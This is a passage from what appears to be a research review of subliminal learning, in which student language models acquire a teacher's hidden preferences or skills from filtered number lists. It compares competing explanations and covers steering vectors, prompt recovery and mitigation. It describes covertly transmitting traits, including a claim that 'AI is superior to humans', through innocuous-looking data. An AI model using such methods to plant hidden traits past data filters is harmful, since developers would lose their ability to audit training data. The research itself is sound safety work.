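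A different model would have different side effects, so it should learn little from the lists. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict, while Qwen's own vectors made them easier to predict. They also trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on lists from the 7-billion-parameter cat teacher. The student of the same size named cats in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%. For the other four sizes, the rate changed by −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points.

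Ethan Hadley and Eren Gultepe tested the role of such side effects in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If numbers carried the preference through real associations, such as nine with a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence against an explanation based on the numbers' meaning. However, the noise also affected the embedding weights and may have created new accidental overlaps between tokens, so the result is compatible with both the token view and the concept view.

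### Teachers biased by a trained vector

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, made the vector the starting point. They do not extract it from a prompt. They freeze the model and adjust a vector v until it makes the target answer as likely as possible, minimizing

−log p("owl" | question, v)

averaged over questions about a favourite animal. They then add v to the hidden states at every position and in nearly every layer while the teacher writes numbers. They use the greatest strength at which the model still follows the request. Students train on 10,000 of the filtered lists, the usual number, and pass over them four times.

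Across nine animals, steered teachers transmitted their preferences better than prompted ones in all four models tested: Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini. With a prompted teacher, only Qwen's students showed a clear effect.

Morgulis and Hewitt also used eight sentences as targets, including "AI is superior to humans" and "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". Students assigned these sentences a higher probability if their teachers were steered, but not if their teachers were prompted to give the sentence as every answer. This is a weaker kind of transfer than the animal results, because students seldom produce the sentences. Morgulis and Hewitt therefore measured the average probability of each token given the ones before it. That average would also rise if the vector made "AI", "superior" and "humans" more likely everywhere, so it doesn't show that students acquired the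 claim as a whole.

The internal measurements are more precise. When Morgulis and Hewitt started steering the teacher at a later layer, the layer at which the student's shift best matched the vector also moved later. When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the student generally shifted the opposite way. The shift was about as strong on questions unrelated to numbers or animals, such as one about the capital of Bulgaria. For steered teachers, this directly supports the assumption that a shift learned on number lists carries over to other contexts. The token view also depends on that assumption.

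They then tried to recover the vector from the lists alone. They froze the untrained model and trained only one new vector, its strength and the range of layers where it applied. For Qwen, the recovered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original for the owl and 0.72 for the cat. For the sentences, the similarity ranged from 0.97 for the claim about AI to 0.16 for one about the end of the world. Two random vectors in a space of 3,584 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so even 0.16 is well above chance. GPT-4o could often identify the original target from the output of a model steered with the recovered vector.

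Morgulis and Hewitt could recover the vector because their search had the same form as the original intervention, which added one direction across a continuous block of layers. They could not recover a vector in preliminary experiments with prompted teachers.

### The dispute over optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with very large gradients don't dominate the update.

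Blank and colleagues found that Qwen acquired the cat preference with Adam but not with SGD. The difference remained when they tuned the learning rates to give both students about the same training loss, so the SGD student had not simply learned less about the numbers. They traced the failure to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients. The gradients on cat lists pushed the hidden state slightly but consistently towards v_teacher, but under SGD these few weights overwhelmed that push. Restraining the outliers was enough for transfer, which occurred even when they froze the tenth of the weights to which Adam gave the smallest scaling factors and used one common factor for the rest. Blank and colleagues say they have no principled explanation of why this scaling is necessary.

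Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer with plain SGD after searching for suitable settings. For Qwen, they used a learning rate of 0.3, 1,500 times the rate they used with Adam. They also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, so in their experiments the effect needed neither an adaptive optimizer nor LoRA.

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' headline claims do, because the teachers were different. Blank and colleagues' SGD experiments used prompted teachers, and Morgulis and Hewitt's used steered ones, which transmit a stronger signal. The teachers also differed in the full fine-tuning experiments. When Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, they found no transfer from prompted teachers in any of three models. Vectors from steered teachers did transfer to fully fine-tuned students, but less strongly than with LoRA.

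Subliminal transfer as such therefore doesn't require Adam. It is less clear whether transferring a prompted preference does. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, Nief and colleagues achieved transfer with SGD too, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the result with those settings.

### Do prompted students imitate a vector at all?

A result from Hadley and Gultepe seems to contradict Blank and colleagues' central claim. They compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted teachers in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make a vector for cats, they recorded the hidden state after the request "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over 55 animals.

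In students of the steered teacher, the shift in the hidden states closely matched this vector, and the match peaked sharply at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of the prompted teacher showed no such peak at any layer, although their preference for cats was at least as strong. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that the numbers transmit both the preference and the way the experimenter gave it to the teacher.

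The comparison is not entirely fair to the concept view. Blank and colleagues compared prompted students with the shift that the love prompt produces on number requests. A vector for talking about cats could point in a different direction, so a student might resemble only one of them.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Hadley and Gultepe froze the model and trained a single vector at one layer directly on the number lists, without assuming its direction. The trained vector transferred the preference even better than LoRA did when the lists came from steered teachers, but produced no reliable transfer when they came from prompted teachers. Together with Morgulis and Hewitt's failed recovery, this is good evidence that a prompted preference is harder to compress into one vector than a steered one.

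Both findings could be correct. A prompt changes the hidden states at every layer and the attention patterns between tokens, and LoRA can imitate many of these changes at once. Their average may contain a strong component that makes the student name cats, which Blank and colleagues can extract. When training can change only a single vector, it finds whichever direction best predicts the numbers, which may not be the direction for cats. The groups also mostly used different models. On the present evidence, a single vector summarizes well what prompted students acquire in Qwen, though less completely than it does for steered students.

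### Why the student needs so many lists

The student needs thousands of examples, which is surprising if it has to learn only one direction. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) traced this to token sampling in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. They used steered teachers and had the student learn a single vector, so they could measure exactly how much of the teacher's vector it recovered. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while one trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled fell well short of that even with tens of thousands.

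Their explanation starts from the first training step. If Δ is the teacher's vector, the step does not point along Δ but approximately along

F Δ

where the matrix F, known as the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly each direction in the hidden state affects the number predictions. Directions with a large effect dominate, and those with a small effect barely register. Further steps correct the distortion. In a direction whose effect has size λ, the share recovered after k steps at learning rate η is

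1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

For example, a direction with ηλ = 0.5 is 99.9% recovered after ten steps. A direction with ηλ = 0.005 is 5% recovered after ten steps and needs about 500 to reach 92%.

The same correction amplifies the noise from sampling. With N tokens, the variance of the error in a fully corrected direction approaches 1/(Nλ), so the weaker direction in the example has 100 times the error variance of the stronger one. Training longer on the same lists recovers more of the vector at first and then mostly adds noise. Chen and colleagues found that the best stopping point with 500 lists was after 100 updates. Each time they doubled the data, it came later, at 190, 330, 560 and then 880 updates.

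Chen and colleagues also found that having the teacher answer the same 500 requests repeatedly worked as well as writing new ones. The extra data is needed mainly to average out the teacher's random choices. This supports the argument that sampled text carries the same information as the full probabilities, with noise added, though they caution that they haven't tested it on prompted teachers or LoRA students.

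### How few dimensions are enough

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how training a model on one kind of input can change its answers to another. The analysis uses a kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input alters the model's output on a second. For a simplified case with one training step, the paper shows that if teacher and student start from the same weights, imitating the teacher on unrelated inputs either moves the student toward what the teacher was originally trained to do or has no effect. In an experiment with small classifiers of handwritten digits, students that imitated unrelated outputs on random noise reached 75% accuracy when they shared the teacher's starting weights and about 10% (chance) when they didn't.

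They also tried to estimate how much of the hidden state the transfer needs. They trained Qwen students on the cat teacher's number lists to match a random selection of the 3,584 entries in the teacher's last-layer hidden state. Students that matched a single entry named cats in about 6% of answers. The rate was 50 to 63% with two to five entries and about 88% with 500, compared with about 3% for an unbiased model and 90% for the teacher.

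Li and colleagues' inference that the signal is low-dimensional goes further than the experiment allows. The student matched exact values at every position in thousands of lists, which gave it much more information than the sampled numbers would. Two entries also constrain far more than two dimensions, because every earlier layer contributes to them.

Copying two entries of the last hidden state could hardly make "cat" the most likely answer by itself, so to match them, training must have changed earlier computation in a way that also moved the other 3,582 entries towards the teacher's. The loss involved no token scores, so overlap between the output rows of numbers and "cat" played no part in this training.

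### A direction for a concept or for a word

None of this shows that the student has acquired a concept. A vector that points along the output row for "owl" is also a steering vector. A teacher could have it, a student could learn it from numbers, and removing it would remove the preference, but it would only raise the score of one word. Morgulis and Hewitt's vectors started out close to this, because the optimization aimed only to produce the target text. At high strength, they make the model repeat that text whatever the question. Random vectors also pass from teacher to student, so the direction doesn't have to mean anything to be transmitted.

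To count as a concept here, the direction would have to affect the answers to different questions in different and appropriate ways. Some evidence suggests that it can. When Hadley and Gultepe trained a vector on lists from an owl-steered Llama, the tokens closest to it were "owl", "ow", "noct" and "nest". The last two seem related to nocturnal birds and nests, not just the name. But the teacher's vector came from a request to talk about owls, so it probably already contained these associations.

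Students of prompted teachers provide a better test. Blank and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that loved haiku, and another on numbers from a teacher that behaved like a pirate. The haiku student answered requests to describe a garden or a river with short three-line poems, and the pirate student introduced itself as a pirate captain. A higher score for the word "haiku" could not produce a poem about a river. The paper prints only a selection of the answers, but they are hard to explain unless the students acquired something that affects their writing in general.

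The evidence is thinner for animals. Blank and colleagues argue against token entanglement by saying that a student that loves cats will never name "cat" as its least favourite animal, but they mention this only in passing and report no counts. Their steering experiments also complicate this argument, because adding an animal's vector too strongly made the model name that animal even when asked which one it liked least. They therefore reported only strengths at which this happened in less than 10% of answers to such questions. The same direction can thus act like a preference at lower strengths but simply promote the animal's name at higher ones.

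Nief and colleagues found evidence against a pure word direction using activation patching. They copied internal activations from the first half of a trained student's layers into the untrained model. This reproduced the preference when they copied activations at various earlier positions in the text, but not at the last position before the answer. If the activations directly raised the score of "cat", copying them at the last position should have worked best. Attention in later layers apparently has to process the signal first.

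Hadley and Gultepe's results for prompted students point the same way. They compared the average shift in these students with the output rows, and most of the closest tokens were unrelated to the animal. These tokens included "adorable" and "foxes" for one Gemma student, and "loneliness" and "infants" for another. But Hadley and Gultepe measured the shift on number lists, and it might align better with the animal's name when the student answers a question about animals.

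These findings favour a change earlier in the computation over a direct boost to one word. But they don't show that an owl student represents a love of owls, because an early change might only make "owl" the answer to any question about animals. A more direct test would remove the part of the student's vector that lies along the output rows for "owl" and its variants, then check whether the remainder still produced the preference and whether the student still answered sensibly about its least favourite animal.

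## The instruction view: the student absorbs the teacher's system prompt

Hu and colleagues start from the data, whereas the token and concept views start from a change inside the student. They treat the usual experiment as context distillation, in which developers train a model without a prompt to behave as it would with that prompt. For example, a developer who wanted a politer model could tell it to be polite, collect its answers to customers, and then train it on those answers without the instruction. The owl experiment follows the same steps, but the instruction is to love owls and the requests are about numbers, so the instruction should make no difference to the answers.

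On the instruction view, the student names the owl because it has learned the system prompt that instructed the teacher to love owls. This requires that the number lists contain enough information to infer the prompt, and that the student's training extract it. There is much stronger evidence that the lists contain this information than that students extract it.

### Why the lists identify the prompt

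Let x be a number request, y a reply and s a system prompt, and let s* be the prompt that the teacher actually had. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the student's prompt fixed and changes its weights. Hu and colleagues do the reverse. They freeze the untrained model and ask which system prompt would make it best at predicting the teacher's replies. For any one reply, the loss under a candidate prompt s is

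−log p(y | x, s) = −log p(y | x, s*) + log [ p(y | x, s*) / p(y | x, s) ]

The right-hand side only adds and subtracts the same term. Averaged over requests and over replies drawn from the teacher, it becomes

L(s) = E[ H(p(· | x, s*)) ] + E[ KL(p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s)) ]

where E is the average over requests. The first term is the entropy of the teacher's replies, the part of the loss that comes from the teacher's own randomness, and it doesn't depend on s. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the replies under s differ from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero when s = s*. No prompt can therefore have a lower expected loss than the one that generated the data.

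Suppose, with made-up figures, that a request allows only the replies 087 and 412, and that the owl prompt makes the model choose them 60% and 40% of the time. The expected loss under the owl prompt is 0.673. A prompt that makes the two replies equally likely has a loss of 0.693, and one that raises 087 to 70% has a loss of 0.696. A prompt that reproduces the teacher's frequencies has the lowest expected loss, and one that favours the teacher's preferred number too strongly can do worse than one with no preference.

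This result holds only if the same model writes the lists and scores the prompts. A different model told to love owls would favour other numbers, so the prompt that best fits the lists under that model might have nothing to do with owls. The instruction view can therefore explain why a shared base model matters, about as easily as the other two views can.

### When the answer is unique

Another prompt could tie with s* only if it gave exactly the same probabilities. To rule this out, Hu and colleagues rely on a proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that a transformer almost surely gives any two different prompts different final hidden states.

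Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all possible weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set, and this remains true after a finite number of gradient steps. Hu and colleagues extend the argument from hidden states to output probabilities.

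The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and step sizes between 0 and 1. It fails if, for example, two tokens have exactly the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input. The proof also ignores the finite precision with which computers store numbers, though this seems to matter little in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

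But the theorem guarantees only that different prompts have different expected losses, and the difference may be tiny. 10,000 lists might be far too few to separate "You love cats" from "You adore cats". The theorem also applies to two prompts that differ only by a comma, so we can't infer from it how easily anyone could recover a prompt's meaning.

Real datasets also depart from the derivation because they are finite and experimenters filter them. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen teacher sampled with its default settings, which discard all but the most likely tokens and penalize repetition. The lists therefore come from a somewhat different distribution than the one in the formula, and some other prompt could in principle fit them better than s*. For all four animals tested, though, the true prompt fit better than the average prompt from any search method.

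### Searching for the prompt

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, and similarity of meaning is a poor guide to which ones to try next. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe report that prompts with similar meanings don't produce similar lists. A search that had reached "lion" might therefore be no closer to "cat" than one that had reached "teapot".

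Hu and colleagues get around this with a method called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). An ordinary system prompt enters the model as a series of embeddings, one for each token. SALVE first replaces these embeddings with a soft prompt, a set of 128 vectors that don't have to match any token. The vectors start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them until the frozen model predicts the teacher's numbers as well as possible.

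The soft prompt isn't readable, so the experimenters next have the same model put it into words. They insert the soft prompt in place of the system prompt, ask the model to repeat its system prompt, and start the reply for it, for instance with an opening quotation mark. This works surprisingly well, but the model often answers "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the request instead.

SALVE therefore samples many answers and builds up the text one sentence at a time. In each round, it starts with four partial prompts and samples 16 possible next sentences for each. It then tries each of the 64 results as an ordinary system prompt and measures the model's loss on 256 of the number lists. The four texts with the lowest loss go on to the next round, for up to twelve rounds, and the text with the lowest loss becomes the answer. Neither the training of the soft prompt nor the scoring uses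 any information about animals.

### What the search found

Hu and colleagues ran each method 20 times on Qwen lists, five each for the cat, dog, eagle and owl. The table shows the averages for the main methods. OPRO has another language model read some of the lists and propose prompts, GCG uses gradients to swap one token at a time, and GBDA learns a probability distribution over token sequences. SALVE builds on LARGO, which also puts a soft prompt into words but takes a single answer each time and uses it to restart the training. The last column shows how much of the gap in loss between the empty prompt and the true one each method closed.

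| Prompt | Loss on held-out lists | Untrained model names the animal | Prompts that mention the animal | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | 98% | – | 100% |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | 4% | – | 0% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 | below 0 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 | 47% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 | 63% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 | 65% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 | 76% |

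SALVE's best prompt for the cat lists describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". It is longer than the teacher's prompt and adds details, so SALVE recovers the gist of the instruction but not its wording. The 88% is how often the untrained model names the animal when it is given the recovered prompts, not how often a student trained on the lists does.

The sentence-by-sentence search matters less than the name suggests. When Hu and colleagues sampled a similar number of complete answers and kept the one with the lowest loss, they also recovered the animal in 18 of 20 runs, with a loss of 0.441. Most of SALVE's advantage over LARGO here probably comes from sampling many answers and checking them against the numbers. LARGO sometimes came close but got the animal wrong. For example, its best prompt for the owl lists expresses a passion for "Bumblebee like birds".

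OPRO failed because a reader can't see the preference in the number lists. It produced prompts about solving number puzzles, which predicted the lists worse than no prompt at all. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7, which anyone can see in the resulting lists, and OPRO recovered that instruction in all five runs.

GBDA's prompts are gibberish, yet they predict the numbers almost as well as LARGO's do and hardly change which animal the model names. The best one for the cat lists includes the words "Animals" and "loving" but never mentions cats. A prompt, at least, can apparently reproduce much of the effect that the teacher's prompt has on the numbers without reproducing the preference for cats.

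### Recovery without transfer

The same could be true of a student. The derivation assumes that only the prompt changes, but training changes the student's weights while its prompt stays fixed. Many different weight changes may let the student match the owl teacher's numbers, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that all of them make the student name owls.

Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing recovery with transfer in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each model, they generated lists with a prompted teacher, trained students in the usual way and ran SALVE four times on every dataset. They tried five learning rates and reported results for the one that changed the student most. Even so, the two Llama students showed very little preference for the target animal. SALVE still reliably found prompts that named the animal, including on lists that had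 almost no effect on the student.

A failed transfer is therefore poor evidence that the lists contain no trace of the preference. In these Llama experiments, the information was present, but the student either didn't learn it or didn't express it. This fits Blank and colleagues' argument that students don't learn prompts that a steering vector approximates poorly. The lists could identify such a prompt even though ordinary training failed to reproduce its effect in the student.

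It also limits what we can infer from SALVE's success about the Qwen students that do acquire a preference. SALVE works on the untrained model and the lists and never examines a student, so it would return the same prompt whether an owl student had learned something like the whole instruction, a direction for owls, or only a higher score for one word.

### Diluting the lists

In Qwen, recovery and transfer rise and fall together as the share of examples carrying the preference changes. Hu and colleagues replaced varying shares of the 10,000 examples with numbers that carried no preference, which were either random or generated by a Qwen teacher with its default prompt. The student's preference began to rise at about the same dilution where SALVE began to name the animal. The eagle was an exception, because its students tended to answer "Qwen".

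The derivation suggests why dilution would hurt the search. If a share f of the lists comes from the owl teacher and the rest from a neutral one, the expected loss becomes a constant plus

f · KL(owl ‖ s) + (1 − f) · KL(neutral ‖ s)

where each KL term compares the replies of that teacher with the replies under s. The owl prompt makes the first term zero but now pays a penalty on the neutral lists. If the penalty is as large as the saving, the owl prompt loses its advantage over a neutral one once half the lists are neutral. A milder prompt about owls might still win at that point, so recovery needn't stop exactly there.

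SALVE and the students agree in this experiment, which is consistent with the Llama results. Dilution removes information that both the search and the student need. The Llama students had that information, so their difficulty must come from how they learned from it or how they used what they learned.

### Making training more like a prompt

If students fail because ordinary LoRA training is a poor way to learn a prompt, training that works more like a prompt should help. Hu and colleagues tried two such changes.

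They first added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, both during training and when they asked it about animals. Some students received random tokens and others received emojis unrelated to animals or numbers. They reasoned that training could write the instruction into the hidden states at tokens present in every conversation, and that extra tokens would leave more room for it. Nief and colleagues had already found that the effect weakens when the system prompt differs between training and testing. The extra tokens made transfer much stronger, and the improvement held across a range of learning rates.

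The second change was to train only the embedding matrix, which contains each token's input vector, and freeze the attention and feed-forward layers. This also strengthened transfer compared with the standard recipe. Both changes produced a preference in the Llama students, which had shown hardly any before.

The embedding result shows fairly clearly where the preference can be stored. The number lists provide a training signal only for the embeddings of tokens that occur in them. These include digits, the words of the requests, the default system prompt and the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. A question about a favourite animal shares the system prompt, the markers and a few common words with the training data, but almost nothing else. The preference must therefore reach the answer through these shared tokens, whose altered embeddings act much like SALVE's soft prompt.

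For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained only the unembedding matrix, which has the same number of weights but holds the output rows. This had no comparable effect. It may look like evidence against token entanglement, but the token view makes the same prediction. When only the output rows can change, the gradient for the row of token v at a position where the teacher wrote token t is

∂ log p(t) / ∂uᵥ = (1[v = t] − p(v)) h

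where 1[v = t] equals 1 if v is the token that the teacher wrote and 0 otherwise. The word "owl" never occurs in the lists, so its gradient is always −p(owl) · h. Training can only lower its score in number lists, as it does for every other absent word, and gives it no advantage over "cat" or "dog". Token entanglement works the other way round, with fixed output rows and a moving hidden state. The comparison rules out the output rows as the place where the student learns the preference, but it doesn't test whether overlaps between them matter.

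The two successful changes support Hu and colleagues' claim that the student's training is the bottleneck, but they are weaker evidence that the student acquires an instruction. Altered embeddings of shared tokens could also produce a general direction for owls in later layers, which would fit the concept view. And a student whose training resembles learning a prompt may acquire something more like a prompt than an ordinary LoRA student does.

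### Traits that no prompt describes

The derivation assumes that the teacher had a prompt. Hu and colleagues also ran SALVE on lists from steered teachers, which had no animal prompt. Only 22 of these 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, SALVE tested such a prompt but discarded it because a different text predicted the numbers better. Many of the successful prompts read oddly. One for the wolf is a request for a sentence in the style of ancient poetry, followed by "howling" repeated dozens of times.

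Yet steered teachers transmit preferences more strongly than prompted ones do, so a student can acquire a preference from lists that no instruction seems to describe well. Morgulis and Hewitt's search for a vector, by contrast, failed on prompted teachers' lists. Each search works best when it looks for what the experimenters gave the teacher, whether an instruction or a vector.

Skills are harder for the instruction view to explain, because telling a model to count carefully can't supply a skill it lacks. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words and trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated requests. They removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at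 26.6%. None of the system prompts the researchers tried matched the student's accuracy.

The teacher had learned the skill through fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that absorbing an instruction can't be the general explanation of subliminal learning. At most, it explains cases where the teacher's trait came from an instruction. The experiment doesn't show what an owl-prompted teacher transmits through numbers, because the answers were in prose and the teacher was fine-tuned.

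Even then, students seem to learn something less exact than the prompt. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives teachers prompts such as "My favorite color is emerald" and measures how their students' probabilities for many possible answers change. The probabilities often rise for related traits as well as the teacher's own, whereas a student that had taken in the whole sentence should strongly favour emerald.

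It's also unclear which part of the prompt matters. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that experiments with owl-loving teachers can't show whether a student has acquired the preference for owls or only the concept. The recovered prompts don't settle this, because they also describe the teacher's instruction. The same paper identifies the acquired trait more directly, by comparing the student's LoRA update with directions for words computed from the base model. This measures what the student has learned, but a match with the direction for "owl" would be compatible with an instruction, a concept or a preference for the word.

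## The sceptical view: an effect bound to the training set-up

The token, concept and instruction views each try to explain how a preference gets from the lists into the student, but Nief and colleagues question how robust that transfer is. They call it a LoRA artifact because they found it only at some LoRA ranks and never under full fine-tuning. They also found that it usually vanishes when the student's system prompt changes between training and testing. Later experiments have undermined the LoRA finding much more than the system-prompt finding.

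### An inverted U over LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists per animal, using LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 as well as full fine-tuning. The cat students named the cat in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.4% at rank 128, against 9.5% for the untrained model. These figures form an inverted U when plotted against rank. Other animals peaked at higher ranks. The paper's text gives rank 64 as the best for eagles, owls and wolves, but in its tables only owls peak there. Wolves peak at rank 32 (50.4%) and eagles at rank 128 (71.9%, compared with 35.3% at rank 64). The results vary so much between neighbouring ranks that the exact position of a peak probably means little.

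A student could match the teacher's lists by learning which digits the teacher tends to write. Nief and colleagues regard learning the preference as an alternative solution, which training finds at some ranks but not others. They suspect that the best rank depends on how confident the teacher is about its digits. If the teacher gives one digit most of the probability where the student would choose another, a low rank may be enough. If the teacher splits its probability between two digits, the student may need a higher rank.

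### One learning rate for every rank

All of these students had a learning rate of 0.0002, and Nief and colleagues set α equal to r. This makes α/r equal to 1 at every rank, so the LoRA addition is an unscaled sum of r terms. Adam moves each entry of A and B by roughly the learning rate regardless of rank, so an adapter with more terms changes the weight matrix more at each step. A learning rate that suits rank 8 is therefore likely to be too small for rank 1.

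Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U for cats at this shared learning rate. When they then searched for the best rate at each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly, and transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. They found the same decline for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins in a larger experiment with 25,800 lists. A rank-1 student named the cat in 87% of answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Transfer had therefore been weak at low ranks because the shared learning rate was too small for them, but it still weakened at high ranks after tuning.

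Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text. A developer would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts number lists it hasn't seen. With the rate chosen that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred best at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank. The owl is the standard example in this field, and in these experiments strong transfer of the owl preference needed a higher learning rate than the one that gave the best predictions.

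Tuning also enabled transfer for some animals that had seemed resistant to it. Preferences for frogs and rabbits had failed to transfer in Blank and colleagues' experiments, but Feng and colleagues found that at rank 1 both, along with a preference for kangaroos, transferred strongly within a narrow range of learning rates. A preference for leopards still failed to transfer. Feng and colleagues measured transfer by how often students mentioned the animal when answering two everyday requests. A weak steering vector may therefore make transfer harder, but it evidently doesn't prevent it.

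### More lists, or a penalty on the weights

High-rank students need more data. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 32 and above barely acquired the cat preference, but with 500,000 it transferred strongly and almost equally at every rank Feng and colleagues tested. A fully fine-tuned student also acquired a preference, naming the owl in 86% of answers after training on a million owl lists.

Repeating a small dataset was a poor substitute for using a larger one. Students trained for 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists learned to reproduce their training examples within the first few passes. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at high ranks it remained below that of students trained for two passes over 25,800 lists.

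The same distinction may help explain the dispute over optimizers. In 4,500 steps of plain SGD, a rank-8 student acquired the cat preference from 100,000 different lists but not from 30 passes over 10,000. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the student acquired it even from the repeated lists. This could explain why Blank and colleagues, who used 10,000 lists, saw no transfer with SGD, but not why Nief and colleagues saw transfer with the same number.

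Feng and colleagues regard a low rank and a larger dataset as two forms of regularization, a general name for anything that limits how freely training can fit its examples. If regularization is what strengthens transfer, a direct penalty on the adapter's weights should do the same at a high rank. They tested this by shrinking every entry θ of A and B after each training step. Their L2 penalty is

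θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. Their L1 penalty instead reduces the size of each entry by ηλ and stops at zero. Without a penalty, a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 cat lists almost never named the cat. With the L2 penalty it did so in 78% of answers, and with the L1 penalty in 80%. An unpenalized rank-8 student reached 62%.

The L2 penalty also made the student's update much simpler. Feng and colleagues estimated how many directions contribute substantially to the change in a weight matrix. At rank 128 the number was about 37 without the penalty and 1.4 with it. They suggest that a preference for an animal is a simple change to the model, so training that favours simple changes tends to produce it. A less restricted student can fit its training lists in many other ways, and each new list rules some of them out.

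Restricting which layers can change has a similar effect. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes AI agents that found the inverted U for themselves, then improved transfer at high ranks by confining the adapters to the first 14 of the model's 28 layers. A follow-up with five traits confirmed the improvement at ranks 128 and 256.

But regularization doesn't always strengthen transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty that almost eliminated it. They minimized

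L = L_numbers + λ(t) · KL(base ‖ student)

where L_numbers is the usual training loss and the KL term measures how far the student's predictions on the lists have moved from the untrained model's. The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes and then falls gradually to zero. Ordinary training raised the probability of the target animal by 3.0 points, averaged over five models and the whole course of training. With the penalty, the rise was 0.2 points.

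The two results are compatible because the penalties restrict different things. Feng and colleagues' penalty limits the size of the weights but still allows the student to learn to predict the teacher's numbers. The KL penalty directly penalises changes to the student's number predictions, and the student can learn about the teacher only through those changes. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not measure how well students learned the number task under this penalty. They measured task learning only in a separate experiment with maths problems, where students kept most of their improvement. In the number experiment, the preference may have failed to transfer partly because the students learned less from the lists.

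### What remains disputed about full fine-tuning

The groups mostly agree that full fine-tuning on about 10,000 lists from a prompted teacher transfers no measurable preference, although Morgulis and Hewitt obtained transfer from steered teachers. The groups disagree about the reason. Nief and colleagues infer that the effect is specific to LoRA. Blank and colleagues infer that full fine-tuning reproduces the steering vector too weakly, while Feng and colleagues infer that the student had too few lists.

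The 500,000-list experiment shows that the effect doesn't require LoRA. It is less clear whether a fully fine-tuned student acquires the preference in the same way. In the owl student trained on a million lists, the update was spread over roughly 1,900 terms per matrix. When Feng and colleagues kept only the largest term of each matrix, the student named the owl in 2% of answers. Enlarging that term to the size of the whole update raised the rate to 52%. Keeping the eight largest terms and enlarging them in the same way raised it to 86%, as high as with the full update. The leading terms therefore contain a direction that can produce the preference, but not alone at its trained size. This analysis rests on one training run.

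The evidence for the sceptical view is stronger for a more complex trait. Feng and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name, as Dubiński and colleagues had done. Students then learned to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number lists. Even when the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at LoRA ranks 3 to 8 and weaker at lower and higher ranks, so the inverted U reappeared. Full fine-tuning didn't transfer the behaviour at any learning rate, although it matched the teacher's number predictions as closely as LoRA did. More data might change this, as it did for cats, but nobody has shown that yet.

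### A preference that depends on the system prompt

The second part of the sceptical case concerns the text around the numbers. In the standard recipe, Qwen's default system prompt comes before every training example and every animal question: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Nief and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt or with one that introduces the model as ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. The table shows how often wolf students named the wolf. For each kind of student, it uses the rank that gave the best result with that student's own training prompt. The untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

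| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (rank 32) | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
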